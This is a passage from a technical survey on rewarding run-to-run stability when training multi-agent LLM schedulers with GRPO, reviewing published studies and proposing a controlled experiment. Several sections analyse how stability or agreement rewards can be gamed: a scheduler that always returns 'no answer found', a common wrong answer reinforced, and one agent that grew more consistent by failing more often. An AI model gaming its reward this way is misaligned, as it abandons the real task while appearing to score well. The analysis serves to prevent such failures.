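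Smooth training doesn't guarantee stable results either. Feng and colleagues set out to remove training spikes that come from the normalization step of the GRPO loop. Suppose 90% of the runs in a group succeed, but one agent acts mostly in the difficult ones, so only half of its actions belong to successful runs. Comparing that agent with the group's average makes the mean square of its updates about 4.6 times as large as comparing it with its own average. Using each agent's own average made training smoother for a solver and a verifier sharing one Qwen3-8B model, and raised their mean score on six mathematics benchmarks from 57.8% to 62.3%. The share of questions solved at least once in 16 runs rose from 72.1% to 77.6%. Dividing each mean score by the matching share shows that, with either method, about one run in five failed on questions the system had solved at least once.

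### What a correctness reward does to variance

The within-query variance $p(1-p)$ is highest when the success rate $p$ is 50%, so a hard query becomes less stable before it becomes more stable as training raises its success rate. An increase from 10% to 50% raises the variance from 0.09 to 0.25, and a further increase to 90% brings it back to 0.09. The net effect on a benchmark depends on the initial success rates of its queries, which may be why variance fell in all five settings of the ThinkingBox comparison, where average success was already between 46% and 64%.

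A correctness reward can also make the scheduler stop switching plans. Suppose it chooses the plan with the checker with probability $q$ and the plan without it otherwise. The success rate is $0.5+0.4q$, so increasing $q$ raises the expected reward, and training pushes $q$ towards 1 even without a stability term. But if two plans work equally well, a correctness reward doesn't favor either, so the scheduler may keep switching between them. This may partly explain why training on performance alone made plans less alike in the RobustFlow experiment. Such switching can make costs less predictable and audits harder.

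Greedy decoding removes the scheduler's own random draws without any retraining, but not the variation that reaches it through the agents' outputs.

### Subtracting the variance

The most obvious stability-aware reward is the mean result minus $b$ times its variance, where $b$ sets how much stability matters:

$$f(p)=p-b\,p(1-p).$$

At $b=1$ this simplifies to $p^2$, which is pass^2. For larger values of $b$, the reward can favour failure. Its slope is

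$$f'(p)=1-b+2bp,$$

which is negative when

$$p<\frac{b-1}{2b}.$$

At $b=2$ the threshold is a success rate of 25%. Below it, the reward increases as the success rate falls, because a query that always fails has no variance. Larger values of $b$ raise the threshold towards 50% but never past it.

Suppose the scheduler has two plans for a question about a medieval treaty. One succeeds 40% of the time, and the other stops at once and always returns "no answer found". At $b=2$, the first plan's reward is $0.4-2\times0.24=-0.08$ and the second's is 0, so the useless plan has the higher reward. Whether training settles on the useless plan depends on how often the scheduler chooses it at the start. If the scheduler initially chooses the useful plan less than 62.5% of the time, the overall success rate is below 25% and the gradient shifts it towards the useless plan. Above 62.5%, the gradient shifts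 it towards the useful one.

Subtracting the standard deviation instead of the variance makes this problem worse. The standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ rises infinitely steeply at $p=0$, so a penalty of any size pushes some rarely solved queries towards failure. The threshold is

$$p<\frac12\left(1-\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+b^2}}\right),$$

or about 15% at $b=1$, where the variance penalty is still safe.

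The training procedure can't apply these formulas directly, because it doesn't know $p$. It has to turn them into rewards for individual runs. With $n$ runs of a query, of which $c$ succeed, an unbiased way to follow the gradient of $f$ is to give each failed run 0 and each successful run a reward proportional to

$$1-b+2b\,\frac{c-1}{n-1}.$$

With eight runs and $b=2$, a successful run gets −1 if it is the only success, −0.43 if two runs succeed, and +1.86 if six succeed. The procedure would thus penalize the scheduler for finding the first correct answer to a hard query.

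### Rewarding an unbroken series of successes

Another option is to reward pass^k directly. Its gradient for a single query is

$$\nabla p^k=k\,p^{k-1}\,\nabla p,$$

which is never opposed to the gradient of $p$, so this reward doesn't push any query towards failure. Instead, it largely ignores the hard ones. At $k=4$, a query solved 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.9 and a query solved 10% of the time gets 0.004.

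*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) analyses the opposite case, training for pass@k, where a query with success rate $p$ gets weight $k(1-p)^{k-1}$. This favours hard queries. The table compares the weights that different rewards give to queries with different success rates. A negative weight means that training makes the query fail more often.

| Success rate | Correctness | Variance penalty, b = 1 (pass^2) | Variance penalty, b = 2 | pass^4 | pass@4 |
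|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.004 | 2.9 |
| 25% | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.06 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 75% | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.7 | 0.06 |
| 90% | 1 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 0.004 |

Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, show how to train for pass@k when $n$ runs are available and $n$ is at least $k$. They extend the counting method used to estimate pass@k, crediting each run for the successful groups of $k$ that include it. A failed run can earn something too, because it may belong to a group in which another run succeeded. The same counting works for pass^k, where a group earns a reward only if all its members succeed. Each successful run then gets

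$$\frac{\binom{c-1}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

and each failed run gets 0. With eight runs and $k=4$, a query has to succeed at least four times before any of its runs earns a reward.

In Walder and Karkhanis's experiments, the choice of reward affected how dependable a single run was. They trained two models, each working alone, on mathematics problems, first with an ordinary correctness reward and then for pass@8, which counts at least one success in eight attempts. After the change to pass@8, Gemma 2 9B's pass@1 fell from 22.2% to 20.7%, while its pass@16 rose from 42.6% to 48.4%. Llama 3.1 8B's pass@1 fell from 51.2% to 48.6%, and its pass@16 rose from 56.8% to 61.9%. The gap between pass@1 and pass@16 widened by more than seven percentage points in both models. Training for pass^k might plausibly narrow the gap, but these experiments don't test that.

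### Why right-or-wrong outcomes can only reweight queries

All the rewards in the table depend only on $p$. For any such reward $f(p)$, the gradient for one query is $f'(p)\nabla p$, the correctness gradient multiplied by a number. The reward can change the size of that gradient or reverse it, but can't change its direction in any other way. If the reward always increases with $p$, the plan with the highest success rate is still the best plan. For right-or-wrong outcomes, stability therefore adds no information about a query beyond its success rate.

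The weights still matter because one scheduler handles every query. A change that helps with one query can hurt another, which Barakat and colleagues call *prompt interference*. They show that training for pass@k, which favours hard queries, lowers average accuracy when the changes that help those queries do more harm to the others. Their algebra requires only that no weight is negative, so it also applies to pass^k, where favouring easy queries could lower average accuracy.

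Suppose a change to the scheduler raises the success rate on the canal query from 90% to 91% and lowers it on the treaty query from 30% to 27%. Average accuracy falls from 60% to 59%, but average pass^4 rises from 0.332 to 0.346. Training would therefore discourage the change under a correctness reward and encourage it under a pass^4 reward.

GRPO's normalization step can remove the reweighting entirely. If a developer calculates a group's variance and subtracts the same penalty from every run's reward, the penalty disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. Giving each run separate credit, as in the formulas above, solves only part of the problem. The successful runs in a group all have one reward and the failed runs another, so dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the difference between the two rewards and keeps only its sign.

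With eight runs and $b=1$, standard GRPO therefore makes the same updates as it would with a plain correctness reward, except that a lone success no longer counts. At $b=2$, it also reverses the updates for groups with one or two successes. The normalization removes the extra weight on nearly reliable queries but keeps the updates that push towards failure. To avoid this, a developer can skip the division by the standard deviation or multiply each query's advantages by the desired weight after normalizing.

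With graded results, however, two plans can have the same mean but different variances. For example, one plan might always score 0.7 for quality, while another scores 1.0 or 0.4 with equal probability. A reward based only on the mean would be equal for both plans, but adding a variance penalty favours the steady one.

### Rewarding agreement

An agreement term compares the answers themselves, so it can distinguish a system that always returns 35 from one that returns a different wrong number each time. A simple version gives a run with answer $a_i$ the reward

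$$R_i=\mathbf 1[a_i\text{ is right}]+b\,\frac{m_i}{n-1},$$

where $m_i$ is the number of other runs that gave the same answer. On average, the second part pushes the system towards a higher probability that two runs match.

If $b$ is at most 1, a correct answer always earns at least as much as a wrong answer to the same query. Suppose the canal system returns 35 in 40% of runs, 45 in 35% and 55 in 25%. With $b=1$, the correct answer, 45, earns 1.35 on average, while the more common wrong answer, 35, earns 0.40.

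An agreement term can do harm on queries for which the right answer seldom appears. If a query succeeds in 2% of runs, 85% of groups of eight will contain no correct answer. A correctness reward gives no training signal in those groups, but an agreement term still does. If five runs return 35 and three return 55, each 35 gets an advantage of +0.77 and each 55 gets −1.29. These values are the same whether $b$ is 1 or 0.001, because the normalization scales up even a tiny difference in reward when nothing else separates the runs. Each such round makes the most common wrong answer more common and the right one less likely to appear. A scheduler could also get the maximum agreement reward by stopping immediately on every run and returning "no answer found".

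Rewarding agreement on plans has the same weakness. With ordinary correctness training, Ke and colleagues found that schedulers built on reasoning models drifted towards single-agent plans, while those built on instruction-following models settled mostly on three agents and scored higher. Rewarding agreement would have strengthened both tendencies, including the lower-scoring one.

*Learning to Orchestrate Agents under Uncertainty* (Antony Oliver, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a related penalty. Its scheduler picks one agent for each task to maximize the expected reward minus $\lambda$ times the distance between the agent's usual distribution of outputs and a reference distribution. The distance measures how much probability would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. If two agents have equal average rewards, the scheduler picks the one whose distribution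 is closer to the reference.

Preferring the agent closer to the reference does not always mean preferring the more stable one. If the reference is always 45, an agent that always returns 35 is at a distance of 10, and so is an agent that returns 45 half the time and 25 the other half. If the reference itself varies, a perfectly stable agent is penalized for not varying. Antony Oliver and colleagues tested the method on synthetic and partly synthetic tasks, including a simulated division of cases between people and AI, but did not use it to reduce differences between repeated runs.

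### Keeping the reward from favouring steady failure

One remedy is to reward agreement only among correct runs. A failed run gets 0, even if other runs give the same wrong answer, and a successful run gets 1 plus $b$ times the share of other runs that are correct and agree with it.

If the query has only one right answer, though, all correct runs agree automatically. The expected reward again depends only on $p$, with a weight of $1+bp$, and GRPO's normalization cancels that weight as before. The remedy is more useful when correct runs can differ, for example in their plan or in the details of a long answer. If two plans both succeed 90% of the time, rewarding successful runs for using the same plan encourages the scheduler to use one of them consistently.

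Even this reward can keep the scheduler on the worse of two plans. Suppose it uses plan A in nine runs out of ten and plan B in the tenth, and that A succeeds 80% of the time and B 90%. At $b=1$, A earns 1.38 on average and B only 0.98, because a successful run of B rarely matches another successful run. B earns more only if $b$ is below about 0.2.

Another remedy is an accuracy floor, which applies the stability term only to queries with a high enough success rate and leaves the rest with the plain correctness reward. A floor of 50% is safe for a variance penalty of any size, because the penalty can do harm only when the success rate is below one half. Estimating the success rate from earlier runs prevents a lucky group of runs from both lifting a query over the floor and determining its reward.

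A floor on average accuracy across the whole benchmark gives much weaker protection. Training could turn system A from the earlier example, which solves each of the ten queries 80% of the time, into system B, which never solves two of them, without changing the average.

Developers could also introduce the stability term gradually. Walder and Karkhanis report that changing $k$ during training improved both pass@1 and pass@k. For pass^k, the natural schedule would start at $k=1$, the ordinary correctness reward, and raise $k$ once most queries succeed more than half the time. This would give hard queries time to improve before a higher $k$ reduces their weight, but the idea is an untested analogy with the pass@k result.

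### The cost of running each plan several times

Training for whole-system stability doesn't necessarily require extra runs. The GRPO group already contains many independent runs of the same query, including the scheduler's own random choices, and the per-run formulas for the variance penalty, pass^k and agreement need only one execution of each plan.

Repeated execution is necessary when the stability of a particular plan matters. In a system that reuses one approved plan, like Microsoft's troubleshooting system, the reward should depend on how much the results vary under that plan, which can't be measured from a single execution. Executing each of the $K$ plans in a group $m$ times raises the number of runs for a query from $K$ to $Km$.

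Ke and colleagues list a batch size of 64 and a group size of 32. If the batch size counts queries, one training step takes 2,048 runs. At the cost they measured on GPQA questions, the step would cost about \$0.70, or about \$6 if each plan were executed eight times. ToolOrchestra, a trained scheduler that chooses one call at a time, cost them about 80 times as much per question, so the same step would cost roughly \$60 with one execution of each plan and \$480 with eight.

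The alternative is to keep the number of runs fixed and try fewer plans. For example, 32 runs can test 32 plans once each or eight plans four times each. Running each plan four times gives more information about it but reduces the chance of finding a good plan. Trinity already runs every candidate coordinator 16 times, for a total of 512 runs per iteration, and uses only each candidate's average result. If several of those runs repeated the same query, they could also be used to estimate stability without adding runs.

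A reward that requires all $m$ executions to succeed can take fewer than $m$ executions to compute, because the procedure can stop at the first failure. With $m=5$, a plan that works half the time needs 1.9 executions on average, while one that works 90% of the time needs 4.1, so most of the executions go to plans that might earn the reward.

Other savings can distort the measurement. Replaying stored search results avoids repeating the searches, but it hides variation from the search engine. Limiting the agents' reasoning and output during training is also risky. Ke and colleagues trained their scheduler with agents at low reasoning effort and a default limit of 512 tokens. When they raised the effort in testing without raising the limit, performance didn't improve because more answers were cut off. A plan that gives steady results when agents write briefly may not do so when they write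 at length.

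## What experiments show about training or selecting for stability

A limited search found no study that trained a multi-agent scheduler with a reward for run-to-run stability, though unpublished work may exist. Zhang notes that, as of May 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appeared to have said whether they use reinforcement learning to train the orchestration in their coding products, Codex and Claude Code.

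Published schedulers learn from rewards for things other than run-to-run stability. Liu and Xiong reward the result and penalize each call. *E³-Orch* adds a reward for well-formed, executable plans, and *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) rewards accuracy and speed. RobustFlow does train a scheduler to write consistent plans, but mainly across different wordings of a task, and its scores don't cover the final answers. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* lists the effect of fine-tuning on consistency as a topic for future work.

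The closest evidence comes from experiments on single agents, debates, prompts and workflow searches. These experiments need a control that is trained or selected only for correctness, because rewarding correctness alone can make a system more stable, as may have happened in the ThinkingBox comparison.

### Rewarding a single agent for repeating itself

Abichandani and colleagues come closest to the question. They train single tool-using agents with a reward based on *recursive semantic divergence*, a measure of how differently two runs unfold from the same point in a conversation. GPT-4.1 compares what the two runs do at each step. The distance $d$ is 0 if the actions are equivalent, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 otherwise. The divergence from conversation state $s$ is the expected total, with later steps counting for less:

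$$U(s,s)=\mathbb E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,d(a_t,a'_t)\right],\qquad \gamma=0.8.$$

Suppose one run books a hotel and then a flight, another books the flight first, and both end by confirming the trip. The first two steps count as contradictions and the last as a match, so the total is 1 + 0.8 + 0 = 1.8 out of a possible 5, although the user gets the same bookings. GPT-4.1 also labelled 94% of pairs with the same tool but different inputs as contradictory, so the measure would penalize harmless changes such as a different search phrase.

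Running an agent many times from every point in a conversation would be slow, so the researchers trained a small network to take the conversation so far and predict the divergence. They used 30 runs of each of 13 tasks from τ²-bench, a simulated airline service desk, and 8 runs of each of 29 tasks from ToolSandbox, which covers everyday jobs such as managing a calendar. They then trained the agents with GRPO, using the negative of the predicted divergence as the reward, so the reward doesn't depend on whether the task succeeds.

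The network learned from runs of an already competent agent, so the reward favours conversations from which that agent behaved predictably. The newly trained agent may behave differently.

The researchers tested four Qwen models on both benchmarks. For the two older models, they ran eight test tasks eight times each. Their main score, the area under the progress curve, measures how quickly an agent makes progress. The agents ran at temperature 0, so the differences between runs must have come mostly from the simulated user, the tools or the server.

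Final progress rose in all eight settings, and the coefficient of variation of the main score fell in seven. But this coefficient also falls when the mean rises, as in the FlowScout comparison. The last column of the table removes that effect by multiplying the published average coefficient by the published average score. The result only approximates the standard deviation, because the published coefficient is an average over tasks.

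| Benchmark and model | Mean score, before and after | Change in coefficient of variation | Approximate change in standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox: Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.271, 0.340 | −51% | −38% |
| ToolSandbox: Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.539, 0.555 | −27% | −25% |
| ToolSandbox: Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.405, 0.447 | −11% | −2% |
| ToolSandbox: Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.488, 0.507 | −3% | +1% |
| τ²-bench: Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.200, 0.274 | −31% | −5% |
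| τ²-bench: Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.249, 0.278 | +14% | +28% |
| τ²-bench: Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.627, 0.686 | −20% | −12% |
| τ²-bench: Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.607, 0.650 | −11% | −4% |

Standard deviation fell by more than about 5% in only three of the eight settings. On τ²-bench with the 3B model, nearly all of the 31% improvement comes from the higher mean.

Abichandani and colleagues also report complete successes for the two Qwen-2.5 models, and the pattern is similar. On ToolSandbox, pass^3 rose from 20.0% to 21.4% for one model and stayed at 28.6% for the other. On τ²-bench, it rose from 0.3% to 3.6% and from 0.6% to 3.0%. The single-run success rate rose in three settings but fell from 29.7% to 25.0% for the 7B model on ToolSandbox. That drop is three successes in 64 runs, so it could easily be due to chance, as could most of the gains.

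The study has no GRPO run with a pure correctness reward. The closest comparison is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate expert runs. On τ²-bench, fine-tuning gave a higher pass^3 than the divergence reward, 5.4% versus 3.6% for the 3B model and 7.1% versus 3.0% for the 7B model. On ToolSandbox, the two methods had about equal pass^3, but the divergence reward produced much steadier progress.

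The researchers also mixed the divergence reward with a reward for progress, using the 7B model on ToolSandbox. Pure divergence gave the lowest coefficient of variation, 0.28. It rose to 0.36, 0.37 and 0.42 as the weight on progress rose to 20%, 50% and 80%, so the 80% mixture was less consistent than the untrained model (0.38). Abichandani and colleagues suspect that progress is a noisy signal because much of it comes in the last few turns. They didn't test progress alone, which would have been the most useful comparison. However, the equal mixture had a higher single-run success rate than pure divergence (29.7% against 25.0%).

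On one τ²-bench task, an agent rewarded only for consistency became more consistent by failing more often. Its average progress fell from 0.375 to 0.125 and the standard deviation fell from 0.518 to 0.354, which matches a drop from three successes in eight runs to one. Abichandani and colleagues, who report this case, argue that training didn't collapse into constant failure because the reward network had been trained only on competent behaviour and so had never learned to score useless behaviour highly. That safeguard is fragile, and they expect a weak starting agent to need a correctness reward as well.

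Their way of choosing tasks could also hide this kind of failure. They calculated the coefficient of variation only on tasks where every model of a given size made some progress, because the coefficient is undefined when the mean is zero. If training made a model fail a task completely in all eight runs, that task would drop out of the comparison.

Different measures of consistency didn't always agree either. When GPT-4.1 compared the finished 7B agents' runs directly, divergence had fallen from 0.672 to 0.317 on ToolSandbox but had barely changed on τ²-bench (0.873 to 0.875). Agents trained with another reward, which favoured confident token choices, took more similar actions (divergence on ToolSandbox fell by 40%) but made less consistent progress (the coefficient of variation rose by 32%).

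### Rewarding agreement within a debate

Tang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Variance*, train several agents at once, but they measure disagreement inside one debate and not between repeated debates. Five agents answer a question, discuss it for five rounds, and take a majority vote. The reward for agent $i$ is

$$R_i=w_{i1}\,r_{\text{steady}}+w_{i2}\,r_{\text{agree}}+w_{i3}\,r_{\text{vote}}+w_{i4}\,r_{\text{right}}.$$

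The term $r_{\text{steady}}$ is high when agents rarely change their answers, and $r_{\text{agree}}$ is high when they agree with one another throughout. The term $r_{\text{vote}}$ is high when the final answers agree and removing one agent wouldn't change the vote. Only $r_{\text{right}}$, which is 1 if the vote is right and 0 otherwise, depends on correctness.

Low uncertainty within a debate doesn't guarantee stability across runs. If all five agents answer 45 throughout one run of the canal query and 35 throughout the next, they agree fully in each debate, but the system's answer has changed. Conversely, if the agents split three to two for 45 on every run, the system is perfectly stable even though each debate looks uncertain.

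The same example shows how the reward can favour a wrong answer. If all four weights were 1, a debate in which everyone answers 35 throughout would earn 3.0. A debate that stays three to two in favour of 45 would earn at most about 2.7, even though its final answer is right. The actual weights could make this better or worse. Tang and colleagues give agents with a more uncertain record a larger reward for agreement and a smaller one for correctness. This seems risky because their data show that uncertain debates are usually the wrong ones.

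The reported gains are large all the same:

| Benchmark | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | System uncertainty before | System uncertainty after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 68.4% | 92.3% | 0.285 | 0.058 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 71.8% | 88.7% | 0.235 | 0.068 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 75.4% | 91.5% | 0.225 | 0.052 |

Higher accuracy probably accounts for much of the fall in uncertainty. Before training, system uncertainty on GSM8K averaged 0.67 in debates that ended in a wrong answer and 0.09 in debates that ended in a right one. If those two averages had stayed the same, the rise in accuracy alone would have lowered overall uncertainty to about 0.135, roughly three-fifths of the way to the reported 0.058.

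The study can't show how much the stability terms contributed to accuracy, because Tang and colleagues never trained with the correctness term alone. Removing one stability term at a time lowered GSM8K accuracy to between 84.8% and 88.2%, but the other two remained in each test. Their main trained baseline, an adaptation of MAPPO, reached 73.6%, but they describe it as optimizing for consensus, so it isn't a correctness-only control.

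There are other reasons for caution. When questions are grouped by initial uncertainty, the average gain ranges from 2.1 points for the most certain to 18.3 for the least certain. The three gains in the table average 19 points, but an overall average can't be higher than the highest group average. Tang and colleagues also don't describe how they separated training questions from test questions. The starting accuracy on GSM8K is also low compared with the 87.4% that GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, gets on its own in *HierFlow* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

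### Choosing prompts that give steady replies

Developers can also select for stability without training any model. In *Prompt Stability Matters*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) built Promptor, a system in which a planner divides up a task and writes a prompt for each agent. The system runs each prompt several times and calculates the average cosine similarity of the replies. If the similarity is below a threshold, a reviewer agent decides whether the problem is in the role, task, background knowledge or history, and rewrites that part of the prompt. The system repeats this process until the prompt passes.

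Chen and colleagues justify the approach with a bound on how far the system's result $s$ strays from the result $\hat s$ that the planner intended:

$$P(|s-\hat s|\ge\epsilon)\le 2\exp\left(\frac{-\epsilon^2}{2\sum_i w_i^2\,\text{Var}(x_i)}\right),$$

where $x_i$ is agent $i$'s output, expressed as a number, and $w_i$ is its weight in the result. The argument assumes that the agents vary independently and that their outputs average out to what the planner intended. This leaves out an agent that misreads its prompt the same way every time, and agents that read one another's work aren't independent.

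The bound also fails for agents that make rare but large errors. Suppose a single agent is exactly right 90% of the time and otherwise misses by 10, equally often in each direction. Its variance is 10, so the bound on the chance of missing by 10 is 1.3%, but the true chance is 10%. Lower variance is still a reasonable goal, but the bound doesn't prove that a stable prompt makes the whole system reliable.

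Stability had a correlation of 0.73 with the success rate across 2,000 prompts, each run six times, and it predicted success better than the five other prompt measures the researchers tried. Part of this correlation may reflect task difficulty, since easy tasks tend to produce replies that are both correct and alike.

The researchers then switched off or replaced parts of the system on 50 programming tasks, running each task five times. The full system was correct 91% of the time, compared with 77% without the reviewer and 83% when the reviewer used differences between token probabilities instead of cosine similarity.

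The 14-point difference doesn't isolate the effect of selecting for stability, because removing the reviewer removes both the prompt rewriting and the stability check. A better control would rewrite prompts just as often but choose between them by correctness, or at random. Chen and colleagues also report only the averages of the five runs. They could have calculated pass^5 from the same data, which would have shown whether steadier prompts made the finished system steadier.

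### Choosing workflows that give steady results

HierFlow searches for a new workflow for each query. It divides the query into subtasks, generates several small programs for a subtask, and has a language model score them. Li and colleagues run each candidate program three times on the same input, at temperatures of 0, 0 and 0.2, and reduce its score if the results differ:

$$S=S_{\text{base}}\,(1-\gamma\cdot\text{Uncertainty}).$$

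Multiplying is safer than subtracting a variance penalty, because a steady program can never score higher than its base score. Suppose one program has a base score of 30 out of 40 and an uncertainty of 0.2, and another consistently fails with a score of 5. With $\gamma=1$, the first program's score drops to 24 and the second's stays at 5. The check may miss a lot of variation, because two of the three executions use temperature 0 and the third is close to it. If the dispersion comes from the language model's scores, it also includes the judge's noise.

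HierFlow had the highest average score of the 12 methods tested, 78.7% against 77.4% for the runner-up. The researchers evaluated it on held-out test sets and didn't train it on the rest of the data. They tested removing the division into subtasks, the revision of that division, the search over programs, and the rule that decides when to search, but never the stability penalty. They say $\gamma$ can be set to zero but don't report the value they used, so it is unclear how much the penalty contributed to the result, if anything.

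Over three runs, HierFlow's total score had a standard deviation of 0.35 to 0.91 points, depending on the benchmark. This was the lowest or second lowest of the seven automatic methods on every benchmark, which is mildly encouraging, but a single call to GPT-4o-mini varied less on four of the five. Three runs also give only a very rough estimate of the standard deviation. The total can stay steady even when results on individual queries change, as earlier examples showed.

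### Less variation between trained copies

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) uses very similar vocabulary but studies noise in *reward models*, which predict how much people will like a response, rather than the run-to-run stability of multi-agent systems. Ten reward models trained on the same data with the same settings gave clearly different scores to the same answer about who created Superman. A language model trained on one of them may therefore learn to exploit its errors.

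They modify PPO, a reinforcement-learning method related to GRPO, so that it maximizes

$$r-\sigma^2\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)},$$

where $r$ is the estimated reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of that estimate, and $\pi/\pi_0$ compares the response's new probability with its original one. The less certain the reward, the more training discourages the model from changing how often it gives that response. Ordinary PPO, as they write it, has 1 in place of $\sigma^2$.

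For each of seven pairings of a language model with a source of rewards, 80 copies of the model were trained with ordinary PPO and 80 with a modified version. The average reward was statistically the same for both methods, but its variance between copies was 2.5 to 9 times lower with the modified version. With GPT-2, 29% of the copies trained with ordinary PPO scored below the original model, compared with 5% of those trained with the modified version.

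This comparison is much better controlled than the others, but it measures variance between separately trained models. A developer who trains a scheduler once and deploys it would want to know whether that scheduler gives the same answer twice. The comparison doesn't show this, because 80 copies with identical average scores could each give a different answer on every run.

The method may also work partly by keeping every copy closer to its starting point. In six of the pairings, a language model supplies a range of plausible scores, and a range from 40 to 60 implies a variance of 33. As the formula is written, a response with that range would receive 33 times the ordinary penalty for change. When the researchers narrowed the scale from 1–100 to 1–10, which also shrinks $\sigma^2$, the advantage fell from about 4.5-fold to 1.8-fold. They attribute this to smaller differences in uncertainty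 between responses, but a weaker overall penalty would have the same effect. A comparison with ordinary PPO, using an equally strong penalty on every response, would separate the two explanations.

*Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) uses GRPO to make a single model's investment and job advice consistent across prompts that differ only in references to gender. The training reduced the variation between these prompts. This is robustness to wording, and a model could treat men and women alike on average and still change its advice from run to run.

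### How far each result answers the question

The table compares the five studies whose measures don't depend on rewording. "Accuracy" includes related measures such as task progress and average reward.

| Study | What varies | Did accuracy rise, fall or hold? | Correctness-only control with equal compute? | Held-out queries? | Could higher accuracy alone explain the gain in stability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
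| Abichandani and colleagues | Repeated runs of one agent | Progress rose; complete successes mostly rose | No | Test tasks, but no statement that they were absent from training | Largely, in several settings |
| Tang and colleagues | Answers within one debate | Rose by 16 to 24 points with five agents | No | Split not described | About three-fifths of it on GSM8K |
| Chen and colleagues | Repeated replies to one prompt | Rose by 14 points with the reviewer | No | No model training; the system refines prompts on the task itself | Unknown, as they don't measure the system's stability |
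| Li and colleagues | Three executions of a candidate program | Highest average, but effect of the penalty untested | No | Yes | Unknown, as they never remove the penalty |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Separately trained copies | Held | Yes, for reward instead of correctness | Not stated in the main text | No, but a stronger penalty for change could |

There is some evidence that a consistency reward can make a single agent steadier without lowering its progress, at least on a few tasks. But the only study that trains for run-to-run consistency lacks a proper control. The only study with such a control measures a different kind of variance, so there is no direct evidence that adding a consistency reward to a multi-agent scheduler's training works better than rewarding correctness alone.

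### An experiment that would isolate the effect

A direct test would be to train the same scheduler several times, changing only the size of the stability term. Ke and colleagues' scheduler is a convenient starting point. It is already trained with GRPO on a right-or-wrong reward, and it writes the whole plan in advance, so researchers could record each plan and rerun it.

The simplest stability term is the variance penalty from the previous section, with sizes $b=0$, $0.5$ and $1$, where $b=0$ gives the plain correctness reward. With eight runs and $b=1$, a success would earn 0.29 if two runs succeed and 1.43 if six do. Keeping $b$ at or below 1 avoids rewarding failure. Using three sizes also shows whether a larger term has a larger effect. Such a trend is harder to explain by luck than a single difference between two schedulers.

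All versions should have the same starting weights, agents, tools, training queries and number of agent calls. The researchers must omit GRPO's division by the standard deviation, because it would make the three rewards almost identical. They should also rescale the rewards so that the average update is the same size in every version. Otherwise, when most queries already succeed, the stability term would act partly as a higher learning rate. At $b=1$, for example, a query with a 75% success rate gets 1.5 times its usual weight.

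The number of executions per plan also matters, because a single correct run can be lucky. *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) tested this with two models, each working alone, by generating new continuations from their correct solutions. For short solutions to hard problems, the average accuracy of the new continuations was as low as 74%. If the stability-aware scheduler learned from four executions of each plan and the correctness-only scheduler from one, the stability-aware scheduler might improve only because its reward was less noisy. Both should use four executions, with the correctness-only scheduler rewarded for average correctness across them.

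Training has its own randomness, so each version of the scheduler needs several training runs with different seeds. If the trained schedulers' within-query variance has a standard deviation of 0.01 across seeds, about five seeds per version would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.02 between two versions. The number of seeds needed rises quickly if the standard deviation is larger.

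The test could use 500 held-out queries of familiar types and a separate set of new types. For each query, the scheduler would independently write four plans, and the system would execute each plan twice. Comparing runs of different plans gives the system's within-query variance, with a standard error below 0.008 over 500 queries, and comparing the two runs of the same plan gives the variance within plans. The two variances together show whether the scheduler became more stable by repeating itself or by choosing more dependable plans. The researchers should also report how often the answers agree, since two runs can both be wrong but give different answers.

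The researchers could test whether higher accuracy explains the result by saving the correctness-only scheduler at many points during training and comparing the stability-aware scheduler with the saved version closest to it in accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues' outcome consistency, corrected for the number of runs, is a suitable measure for this comparison.

Even a clear gain at equal accuracy would need careful interpretation. For right-or-wrong results, average accuracy $\bar p$ fixes the total variance:

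$$\bar p(1-\bar p)=\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2.$$

If two schedulers both get 70% of answers right, the total variance in correctness is 0.21 for each. If the stability term cuts the within-query variance from 0.09 to 0.05, the between-query variance must therefore rise from 0.12 to 0.16. The scheduler would solve some queries more reliably and others less often. That could be a good trade for a developer who can send the failing queries to a person, but a bad one if the scheduler now fails hard queries that it used to solve half the time. The researchers should therefore report how many queries moved towards constant success and how many towards constant failure.

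If that second number is high, a possible next step is the method in *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems*, which keeps accuracy above a minimum by automatically adjusting its weight. It could reduce variance instead of delay, but it is less suitable for the first experiment because the relative weight of the stability term would keep changing during training.

The comparison should also include the best fixed workflow and a majority vote, with the same total budget for training and use, because either might be just as stable without a new reward.
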